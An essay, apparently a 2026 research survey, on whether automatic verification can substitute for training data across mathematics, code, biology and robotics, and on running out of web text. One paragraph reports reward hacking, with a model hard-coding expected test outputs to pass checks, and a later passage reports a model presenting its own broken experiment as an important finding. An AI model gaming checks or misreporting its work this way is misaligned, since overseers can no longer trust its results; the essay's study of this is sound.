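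There is good evidence that commissioned data works. Meta commissioned Open Molecules 2025 because chemists lacked such a dataset, and Illumina's atlas helped the company win by a wide margin. The second-place result suggests that shared standards could be nearly as valuable as new experiments, because the two researchers behind it spent much of their effort reconciling different methods and even different names for the same gene. Biohub and its partners plan common identifiers and a single point of access, which would spare others that work.

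Those paying for new data still have to decide what to measure. This was easy for structural biologists, because a folded protein usually has one main shape that stays the same whoever measures it. A cell's response depends on its type, its neighbours, the dose and how long the scientist waits, so researchers can sample only a few of these conditions and must hope that models can predict the rest. The 2026 contest tested that ability, and most of what the models transferred successfully was what the cells had in common. Five years of funding may buy enough variety to change this, but the Protein Data Bank was nearly 50 years old when AlphaFold 2 won its contest.

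## Can cheap checking replace a large body of data?

If a program can check attempted answers, a model can generate its own training examples, so the field doesn't need to spend 50 years building an archive. Such checkers exist in mathematics and programming, and AI has advanced especially quickly in both.

### From marks to training

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published that September. Its engineers started with a pretrained language model. The model wrote many answers to each problem, a program marked them, and training made answers like the correct ones more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, the program used simple rules. It compared the final answer with a known one or ran the model's code, and it also checked the format.

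The training rule, group relative policy optimisation, scores each answer against the others written for the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here r_i is the mark for answer i, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's marks. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which four are correct and get a mark of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer in proportion to the answer's score. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same mark, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

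Rules of this kind were enough to teach an early version, R1-Zero, to reason well without any human-written solutions. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, because a rule that marks the final answer doesn't reward clear writing. For the released model, the engineers first added thousands of examples of readable reasoning. After a round of reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 800,000 examples, which combined its best answers with other material. A last round used a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer.

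AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, doesn't need known answers. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learned to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, it starts with a = 2m and b = 2n and must find a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. If it proposes k = m + n, Lean changes the goal to 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which simple algebra proves. If it proposes k = mn, the remaining equation is usually false and the attempt fails.

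AlphaProof searched among possible proof steps much as AlphaZero searched among moves in Go. It practised on millions of mathematics problems written in ordinary language, which a language model had translated into Lean. Even a bad translation could be useful, since Lean can check a proof or a disproof of any properly written statement. For the hardest problems, the system generated millions of variants and trained on them before returning to the original. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. This score was equivalent to a silver medal, although the computation took days.

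The essay *Rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own tests, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems that a program can check only because somebody knows the answer. Much of DeepSeek's mathematics training relied on known answers, so it needed a collection of solved problems, which is itself a dataset. The proof checker Lean needs only a precise statement of the problem to check a proof, so it can also check proofs for problems that nobody has solved.

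### What makes a field easy to check

Jason Wei, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025) that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A Sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but only a few seconds to check. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible and easy to verify. His five conditions for verifiability are that people must agree on what a good answer is, and the check must be fast, easy to run in bulk and consistent from one run to the next. It should also be graded, so that a better answer gets a better mark.

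A graded mark lets a model learn from partial success before its first complete one. A program that passes 30 of its 40 tests scores higher than one that passes 10, whereas a long proof with one faulty step fails. A robot pouring water could get a partial mark for the share that reached the glass, but the task wouldn't meet the condition of running in bulk, because somebody has to refill the jug and wipe the table.

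The check must also be hard to cheat. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever passes, so a model can learn to exploit a flaw in the check that honest attempts would never reveal. For example, it can write a program that stores the expected test results and prints them. Tom Reed gives a milder example in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). In the benchmark SWE-Bench, models fix bugs in real software and an automatic grader marks the results. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that the grader accepted.

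Wei notes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing tests or an answer key in advance, but this takes labour. Reed cites the company Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building each training environment to correct a single weakness in a leading model. At that rate, 100 engineers would build about 5,000 a year. A program that checks proofs in every branch of mathematics is far more useful for the labour it takes to build, but few other fields have anything like it.

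### What AI had proved by late 2026

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) describes attempts at ten research problems and notes that it was hard to tell whether such proofs were correct without expert review. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

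By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Lean had checked complete proofs for 42%. The company had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced a result for roughly one in eleven. If the failed attempts cost as much as the others, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000, counting the failures.

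One of the proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It shows in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this theorem is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. To find out whether the theorem is true, a mathematician can read those nine lines and let a computer check the proof.

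Somebody still has to read the nine lines, because Lean checks only the proof of the statement it is given. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) gives a newer example. In December, OpenAI posted six papers arguing that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, so a single counterexample would disprove it. According to a separate build report, Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, which would need a separate check.

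A proof can also be correct but hard to understand. On 26 October, OpenAI released three more discoveries, including a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Moon (2026) summarises them in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* compares the manuscripts to "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

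Other projects used AI to translate existing human proofs into Lean. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents did this in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

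Benchmarks that a program can mark have also stopped being difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI credits the model to advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it's unclear from the score how much of the improvement came from checking.

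### Seconds, weeks and years

Laboratory experiments can also be used to check answers, but far more slowly. The table estimates how many checked attempts a team could afford in a 30-day month with $100,000. The cost of a research proof comes from Leech and colleagues, and the price of a robot arm is Paxton's earlier figure. The other costs are assumed round numbers.

| Task | Time to get a mark | Assumed cost | Marked attempts in a month |
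|---|---|---|---|
| Short proof or program | 10 seconds | $0.10 each | 1,000,000 |
| Robot picking up an object | 30 seconds | three arms at $30,000 | 260,000 |
| Research-level proof | about 3 hours | $100–$1,000 each | 100–1,000 |
| Experiment on cells in a dish | 2 weeks | $20 each | 5,000 |
| Clinical trial with 300 patients | 3 years | $12 million | 0 |

For the short proof, nearly all the money goes on generating the answer. An answer of 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents at $10 per million tokens. Checking it for ten seconds on a processor that rents for 5 cents an hour costs about a seventieth of a cent, so a faster verifier would hardly increase the number of attempts the budget covers. For the clinical trial, nearly all the money goes on the check, and a single trial would use ten years of the budget.

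Picking up an object is quick to check because the robot can drop it back into the bin and try again. If a person needs five minutes to reset the scene after each attempt, as with pouring, the three arms can make about 23,600 attempts a month, and only if people are there day and night. How easy a physical task is to check therefore depends heavily on whether the robot can reset the scene itself.

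The number of rounds matters as well as the number of attempts, because a model can learn from the results of one round before it starts the next. A computer could divide a million short proofs into 1,000 rounds of 1,000. The cell laboratory gets two rounds of 2,500. More money would buy more dishes but wouldn't make the cells respond sooner. But an experiment can return much more information than a pass or a fail. Measuring the activity of every gene after a single intervention gives about 20,000 numbers.

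Some computer work is also slow to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a better way of training models. Success was easy to measure, but each measurement required a training run. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement from a method that human researchers had recently devised. Slow feedback is probably only part of the reason for this shortfall, because each attempt also depends on having a good idea.

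### A language model that ran experiments

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company with automated biology laboratories, reported a useful test in which GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's robots, tried to make a protein more cheaply. It used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein in a small well of liquid using the contents of broken-open cells, so nobody has to keep cells alive. The model chose the ingredients for each well, robots mixed them, and an instrument measured how much protein appeared. The model then used the results to plan the next round.

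Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein by about 40%. People still prepared the reagents and loaded the machines. The task met most of Wei's conditions, since each mixture gave a numerical result, many could run at once, and a reaction took hours instead of weeks. The saving was for one standard test protein, which is unusually easy to measure because it glows. About 6,000 mixtures per round is a lot for a laboratory but tiny compared with the number of attempts in reinforcement learning on a computer.

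### Did checking replace the text?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the best human data will soon run out, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They think agents should instead learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and they expect this experience to overtake human data. A health assistant, for example, could be scored on its user's heart rate, sleep and activity.

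AlphaProof, one of the main examples, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more. Checking multiplied the supply of proofs a thousandfold, but the system still needed the human proofs to start. At the rate of the cell laboratory in the table, checking 100 million attempts would have taken nearly 1,700 years.

How much a model can learn from checked attempts depends on how often it succeeds at the start. In Steven Byrnes's made-up example, a pretrained model has a 0.1% chance of proving a hard theorem. A group of 16 attempts then has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct proof, so about one group in 63 gives the model something to learn from. An untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance, so no realistic number of attempts would produce a first success to learn from.

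*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, which gave exact control over their training data. Reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new kind of story if about 1% of the pretraining examples came from such stories, but it did not do so reliably with 0.1% or none. Learning from a verifier therefore seems to need far less data than imitation does, but it still needs some.

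The projects that formalised human proofs depended on text even more directly, because the agents followed a route laid out in thousands of pages. Even the new zeta-function proof is presented as making two existing methods work together. Code had an equally good start. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, making up for its absence in AI programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He believes most other tasks are in the position programming would have been in without the internet, because the web contains advice about them but no record of the steps involved in doing them.

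AlphaZero is the exception, as it learned without human games. Even two players who move at random in Go will finish a game with a winner, so the program got useful feedback from its first game. A random string of symbols, by contrast, almost never proves anything. Engineers can sometimes give a machine the same advantage by making the first successes easy, as Yin and colleagues did for their assembly robots, which needed no demonstrations. Good checking can therefore replace a large body of data when an untrained system sometimes succeeds, but if it never does, it needs some human examples first.

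### Work that no program can mark

Epoch AI has tested models on work where quality is mostly a matter of judgement. Its October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, used 11 tasks from the group's own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each of six models got a workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt, with no human help. People then graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues.

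*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Lean would have rejected a proof with a comparable mistake at once, but nothing in this task signalled that the experiment had gone wrong.

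The November round used newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and usually settled for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This weakens the case for having a model mark its own answers where no program can, since training on those marks would strengthen the wrong habits.

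Missing verifiers may not be the only cause. In Reed's view, text also seldom records how people did judgement-heavy tasks, so the test can't separate a shortage of checking from a shortage of data. Progress has also continued. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best system automated 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, a rapid rise that still left most projects unautomated.

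### Can a prediction stand in for an experiment?

If real experiments are too slow, a laboratory can train a network on past results and use its predictions to score new candidates. A prediction takes seconds, so a drug designer could apply the methods that worked in mathematics. DeepSeek did something similar when it used a network to predict people's preferences.

A simple calculation shows how valuable an imperfect predictor can be. Suppose the true quality of candidate drugs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0, and the predictor's errors follow a separate curve of the same width. Choosing the best of N candidates by their predicted scores gives an expected true quality of

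$$\frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. For 10,000 candidates, m_N is about 3.85, so with σ = 1 the chosen drug has an expected quality of 2.7. A laboratory that could test only 100 candidates, but did so perfectly, would expect its best to reach 2.5. The cheap and rather inaccurate method wins slightly because it covers a hundred times as many candidates.

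The advantage disappears if the predictor is much worse on some candidates than on others. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 are unlike anything in its training data, and its errors on those are five times as large. Some of these 100 drugs will get extremely high scores by mistake, and one of them will almost always come first. Its expected true quality is 2.5 divided by √26, or about 0.5, which is not much better than that of a drug picked at random. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it generates new candidates, moving towards those the predictor overrates most.

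This worry is realistic in drug design, where programs that predict how a drug binds to a protein do worse on unfamiliar molecules. CellGemma's errors did less harm because its developers chose from existing compounds and tested their choices in the laboratory, so a wrong prediction led only to a failed test.

A predictor is safest when designers stay near its training data, or when they regularly test the designs it ranks highest and retrain it on the results. Testing and retraining were quick for GNoME because each test was another calculation. Reed doubts that any simulation could supply such tests for tasks that depend on what customers or opponents want, since that information doesn't exist until they act. Cells can be tested, but if each test takes two weeks, a laboratory that runs one round of tests at a time can correct its predictor only 26 times a year.

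## Does running out of text erase language's advantage?

Training with a checker works best for a model already trained on a lot of human writing, and developers are quickly using up the supply. If language led because so much data already existed, it might lose its lead when that data runs out.

### How much usable text exists

The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

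They began with the size of the web. Google's index contained about 250 billion pages, an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

$$\frac{250\times10^{9}\times 7{,}000}{4}\approx 440\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

Each of these inputs is uncertain. When Villalobos and colleagues treated them as ranges, the middle estimate came to 510 trillion.

Much of this text is junk. Experiments with filters suggested that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of quality, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. A model can also learn from the same text more than once, so the team counted it up to five times. For example, keeping a quarter of the text and counting it two and a half times gives about 320 trillion. The headline figure therefore already includes repeated text, and the amount of unique text behind it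 is probably closer to 100 trillion tokens.

In 2022, Epoch estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it all by 2024. That estimate was far too low. Epoch had assumed that books, scientific papers and similar sources made up about half of good training data, but later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could work better than collections with that mix.

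### Why a bigger stock buys little time

Villalobos and colleagues found that the training sets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year, whereas they expect the web's text to grow by only 0% to 10% a year. Their middle estimate for when a single training run would use the whole stock of text was 2028, with an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model costs less to run. If they use five times the recommended amount, the middle estimate becomes 2027.

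Epoch has since published faster growth rates while keeping the same range for the stock. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives 2.7-fold a year. A table of training sets from Epoch AI, which runs to August 2025, gives 3.7-fold. If a training set of D tokens grows by a factor g each year and the stock S grows by a fraction h, they meet after t years:

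$$t=\frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln\left(\frac{g}{1+h}\right)}$$

One of the largest datasets in Epoch's table is the 36 trillion tokens used to train Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025. The next table starts from that figure and assumes a stock of 300 trillion tokens that grows 5% a year.

| Yearly growth in training sets | Years until one run uses the whole stock | Extra years if the stock were ten times larger |
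|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 2.7-fold | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 3.7-fold | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Even a tenfold larger stock of text would postpone running out by less than three years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social networks and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using this private text would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy, and rival companies control different parts of the supply. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure good sources of text and sometimes paying for them.

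Commissioning enough new text to match a large public copy of the web would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would need a year to produce it, about 70 trillion words. About 440,000 people wearing cameras could record in one year the 100,000 years of data that Goldberg estimates robotics is missing. An hour of film may teach a model less than an hour of reading, but on these figures filling the robotics gap would take far less labour than writing that much text.

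Published training sets have not kept up with the trend. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3 would have reached about 115 trillion tokens by August 2026. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives 17 trillion for a model with 400 billion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, or more than 15 trillion by other developers' methods of splitting text into tokens. Epoch's table lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for the smaller version released the same day, and the larger figure is probably an estimate calculated from the computing power used. The leading laboratories rarely publish their totals, so their newest training sets may be much bigger.

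*AI in 2030* concludes that human text may run out before 2030 but that data in general will not. It suggests that images, video and audio could increase the supply of data tenfold or more, if training on them improves valuable abilities enough. The experiments by Meta and New York University give some reason to doubt that it does, since doubling a training set by adding visual data hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

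### Getting more from the same text

Training a model on the same text several times works well at first. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training on as little as a quarter of the text, repeated about four times, did nearly as well as training on all of it once. After that, each extra pass adds much less, and eventually the model begins to memorise its examples.

How soon that happens depends on the training method. Xu, Wu and colleagues (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026) trained small models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. They used strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking a model's parameters and so discourages memorising. For a model of 257 million parameters, this and other tuning cut the loss on new text from 3.88 to 3.42, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.6 times as much probability. Hiding random words in the input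 during part of the training improved the model further, by about as much as 30% more text would. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) adds two older techniques for saving data: ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models, and distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. In the Chinchilla formula, the cost of having D₁ tokens instead of a larger number D₂ is

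$$L(N,D_1)-L(N,D_2)=\frac{B}{D_1^{\beta}}-\frac{B}{D_2^{\beta}}$$

The number of parameters N drops out, so the formula implies that the shortage costs every model the same.

This affects the forecast of progress after the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate that developers with a fixed stock of text could keep enlarging their models until they had gained as much as they normally would from a hundredfold increase in computing power, after which progress would level off. The computing power behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a hundredfold increase equals just under three years of growth. If scarcity hurts large models more than the formula assumes, the gain will be smaller. However, Xu's largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and the largest dataset had 400 million tokens, so the size of the effect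 in leading models is unknown.

Better filtering accounted for much of the revision to Epoch's forecast, but further gains from it may be smaller. Villalobos and colleagues cite one data selection method that helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and another that helped about as much as adding 20% more data.

### Can a model write its own textbooks?

Developers can also have a language model rewrite existing documents. The sentence about the cook and the jug could become a question and answer or a step in a set of instructions. The facts stay the same, but a model trained on the new wording has different predictions to make about them. Rewritten text is now a standard part of pretraining data.

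Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested whether rewriting helps a developer who has little text and no stronger model to do the rewriting. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each model, they also trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass through the same pages, then on 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. The rewriter turned the pages into mathematical explanations, questions and answers, tables and tutorials. The team counted the computation used for rewriting as part of each model's computing budget.

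To predict the results, the team added a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula:

$$F=P\,(1-R)^{s}\left(\frac{(1-R)D}{T}-1\right)_{+}$$

T is the number of original tokens, D is the number of training tokens, R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and P and s are fitted constants. The fraction gives the number of passes over the originals, and the plus sign makes the penalty zero until the first pass is complete. If D is 30 billion and T is 5 billion, a model trained without rewrites makes six passes over the originals, and the expression in the large brackets equals 5. If half the training tokens are rewrites, the model makes three passes, and the expression equals 2.

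Trained on the originals alone, the 3-billion-parameter model got worse after three passes. Adding rewrites improved results at every model size. For the largest model, the share of rewrites that worked best rose from 13% with the smallest computing budget to 71% with a budget eight times as large.

A model can also do better than the one that wrote some of its training data. In a separate test with plentiful text, the team trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture that was 32% rewrites from an outside model. The new model predicted text better than the outside model on 10 of 16 kinds of web text, with about a tenth as much training computation. The outside model was still slightly ahead on average, largely because it was trained on much more computer code.

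These gains have limits. Rewriting helped less when the team started from a different, apparently stronger collection of pages. The 5 billion tokens are also a tiny fraction of 300 trillion. Roberts and colleagues describe earlier research in which the benefit of synthetic mathematics text levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. Rewriting also cannot add facts that neither the documents nor the rewriter contains, a limit Levine also described for simulated experience.

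The risk is greater when a model writes without a source document. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) warns of model collapse, in which successive models train on synthetic text and rare material disappears. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model trained on those documents writes 1,000 new ones, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none does. If each new model trains only on the previous one's documents, the disease has about a 73% chance of vanishing within five generations. Real models often exaggerate whatever is already common, which would speed up the loss.

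Keeping the original documents in the training data prevents this, because they still mention the disease. Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who replace human text with machine-written text instead of adding to it. The harder problem may be telling the two apart on the web. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were writing about 100 billion words a day in 2024. Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023 to reduce the machine-written text in their data.

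### Has language lost its lead?

On the most pessimistic view, language is now in the same position as robotics because developers who need more data have to pay for it. Language's lead would then have depended on a one-time supply of free text.

Text can be used to train one model after another, whereas oil is gone once burned, so the comparison between text and fossil fuel is misleading here. A person would need about 570,000 years to read 100 trillion tokens, while the half-million hours of data used to train GEN-1 amount to 57 years. Even if no new text were written, language would still have about 10,000 times as much data, at least when measured in hours.

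A second view is that text still gives language an advantage because models trained on it can now produce more training data. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 started its reasoning training with tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable problems and generated trillions of tokens from them, roughly 100,000 for every human one. This worked only because, after pretraining, the model already succeeded often enough to learn from its attempts. The report cautions that a model by itself can generate only data that reflects what it has learned, so it is unclear how far the method extends beyond problems that a program can check.

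Progress since the warnings favours this second view. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* cites Sutskever's phrase "peak data" and Elon Musk's claim that AI had exhausted all human training data. In 2025 and 2026, models nearly mastered the hardest FrontierMath problems and completed several times as many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, although the published training sets did not grow. Progress should have slowed sharply if running out of text had brought language down to the level of robotics.

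But this isn't a clean test, because the text had not run out. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are 12% of Epoch's estimate, so most of the stock may still have been unused. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, pretraining was also still improving. The evidence shows that language models can improve quickly without a published increase in text, but not what happens once developers have used all of it. The fastest gains came in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so a real shortage would probably first slow progress on work that programs can't check.

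### What other fields inherit

A third view is that language's lead was temporary but that other fields now benefit from it. A robotics company that builds on a model trained on the web benefits from that training without having to collect the data.

In the *ScaleVLA* experiment, the largest pretrained model nearly doubled the smallest one's success on one set of simulated tasks. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, would need about 40 billion tokens of pretraining, and the largest, with 552 billion, about 11 trillion. GEN-1's half-million hours contain only about 18 billion frames, so no robotics company could have supplied enough data to pretrain the largest model from its own recordings.

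In the experiments with π0.5 and at the Toyota Research Institute, web data and written descriptions helped robots with unfamiliar objects and tasks but did little for tasks the robots had already practised.

What robots inherit from language models also depends on the same stock of text. If larger language models stop improving because there is no new text to train them on, robots will gain less from each new model. Better post-training can still help indirectly, because stronger models can do some of the engineering work, such as building robot simulations and planning laboratory experiments.

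*AI in 2030* predicts that specialist data will remain crucial where other data is unlikely to transfer and where collecting the specialist data takes special skills or equipment. It gives the structure of biological molecules as an example. Data from the cell experiments behind CellGemma and recordings of the forces at a robot's fingertips also fit this description.

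## When does each side expect physical and scientific automation?

People have to measure the forces at a fingertip and the responses of a living cell because they can't copy that data from the web. Forecasters disagree about how long this will hold back robots and laboratory science.

The roboticist Sergey Levine gave dates on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, a month after Goldberg's editorial on the 100,000-year gap. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the wait would be far longer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast for science in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and the researchers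 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published an opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

| Who | What they forecast | Date | Belief about data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (Tesla) | humanoid robots replace factory workers | within a few years of 2025 | video of people at work can teach robots to use their hands |
| Levine (Physical Intelligence) | a robot does one useful job competently | hoped for by 2026 or 2027 | one narrow job is enough to start collecting data |
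| Levine | robots run households on their own | median of 2030 | working robots will supply much of the missing data |
| Goldberg | general-purpose robots | eventually, but later than promoters say | the gap is huge, and conventional engineering can help to close it |
| Brooks | the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity | after 2035 | robots need touch data, which nobody can yet record and replay |
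| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI", which might arrive in 2026 | missing data slows research at first, but clever researchers find ways around it |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | the forecast covers office work, so physical data hardly enters it |
| Kapoor and colleagues | AI changes society at the speed of people and organisations | no date | AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check |

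Several of these people have money at stake. Musk, Levine and Amodei run or co-founded companies that sell the kind of technology they make forecasts about. Brooks's company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask him why he bothers, since they expect humanoids to take over soon.

### How soon could a robot run a house?

Levine describes a robot that could work for six months or a year after its owner told it once to, for example, make dinner at six, do the laundry on Saturdays and discuss the shopping every Monday. When the interviewer pressed him for a date, he gave a median estimate of five years, if the research went to plan and his field was a bit lucky. He cared more about when robots would start learning from their own work, and hoped to see one doing a useful job within a year or two.

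Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and driverless taxis still serve only some cities, which suggests that physical automation could be slow. Levine replied that software in 2009 understood scenes poorly, so a car that did well in a demonstration failed elsewhere. A robot can also learn from mistakes such as breaking a plate, whereas a car's mistakes are too dangerous to learn from. A model trained on the web can also guess what might happen on a slippery floor without having fallen on one.

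He said his team found another way to collect data while developing π0.5. Once the model was good enough, a person could improve it by standing beside the robot and telling it to pick up the cup and put it in the sink. Someone still has to be there, but talking is easier than steering two robot arms.

The near-term hope has had mixed results. GEN-1 reached 99% on three jobs in April 2026, which suggests that narrow work is within reach. But in September 2026, Steve Newman wrote in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that physical AI was still mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos, and warned that a video might show the one success in 100 attempts. Levine's two years run until September 2027, so he may still be right.

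In January 2018, Brooks predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026, and that an expensive product would arrive no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In July 2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had still seen no such demonstration, and he dismissed the homes in videos of humanoid robots as film sets with wide, clear walkways.

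Robots have worked in real homes, including in the Physical Intelligence and Xiaomi experiments. Those experiments tested how robots handle objects, but Brooks also wants a robot to cope with steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. His earliest date for an expensive product matches Levine's median, but his product only has to get around the house, while Levine's also has to cook dinner.

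### The missing record of touch

Brooks accepts that learning from large datasets worked spectacularly for recognising speech, labelling images and producing text, but argues that in each case people had already worked out which parts of the signal mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had learned to compress speech so that a distant listener could still understand it, and speech software uses methods from that work to prepare its input. Similarly, cameras let people see a distant scene, and writing lets them read words long after the writer has died.

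Touch has no equivalent of writing. No device can record what a cook's fingers feel on the handle of a wet jug and replay it to somebody else. Levine's point about text was that people had written down the results of their thinking. Brooks starts earlier, with the invention of writing itself.

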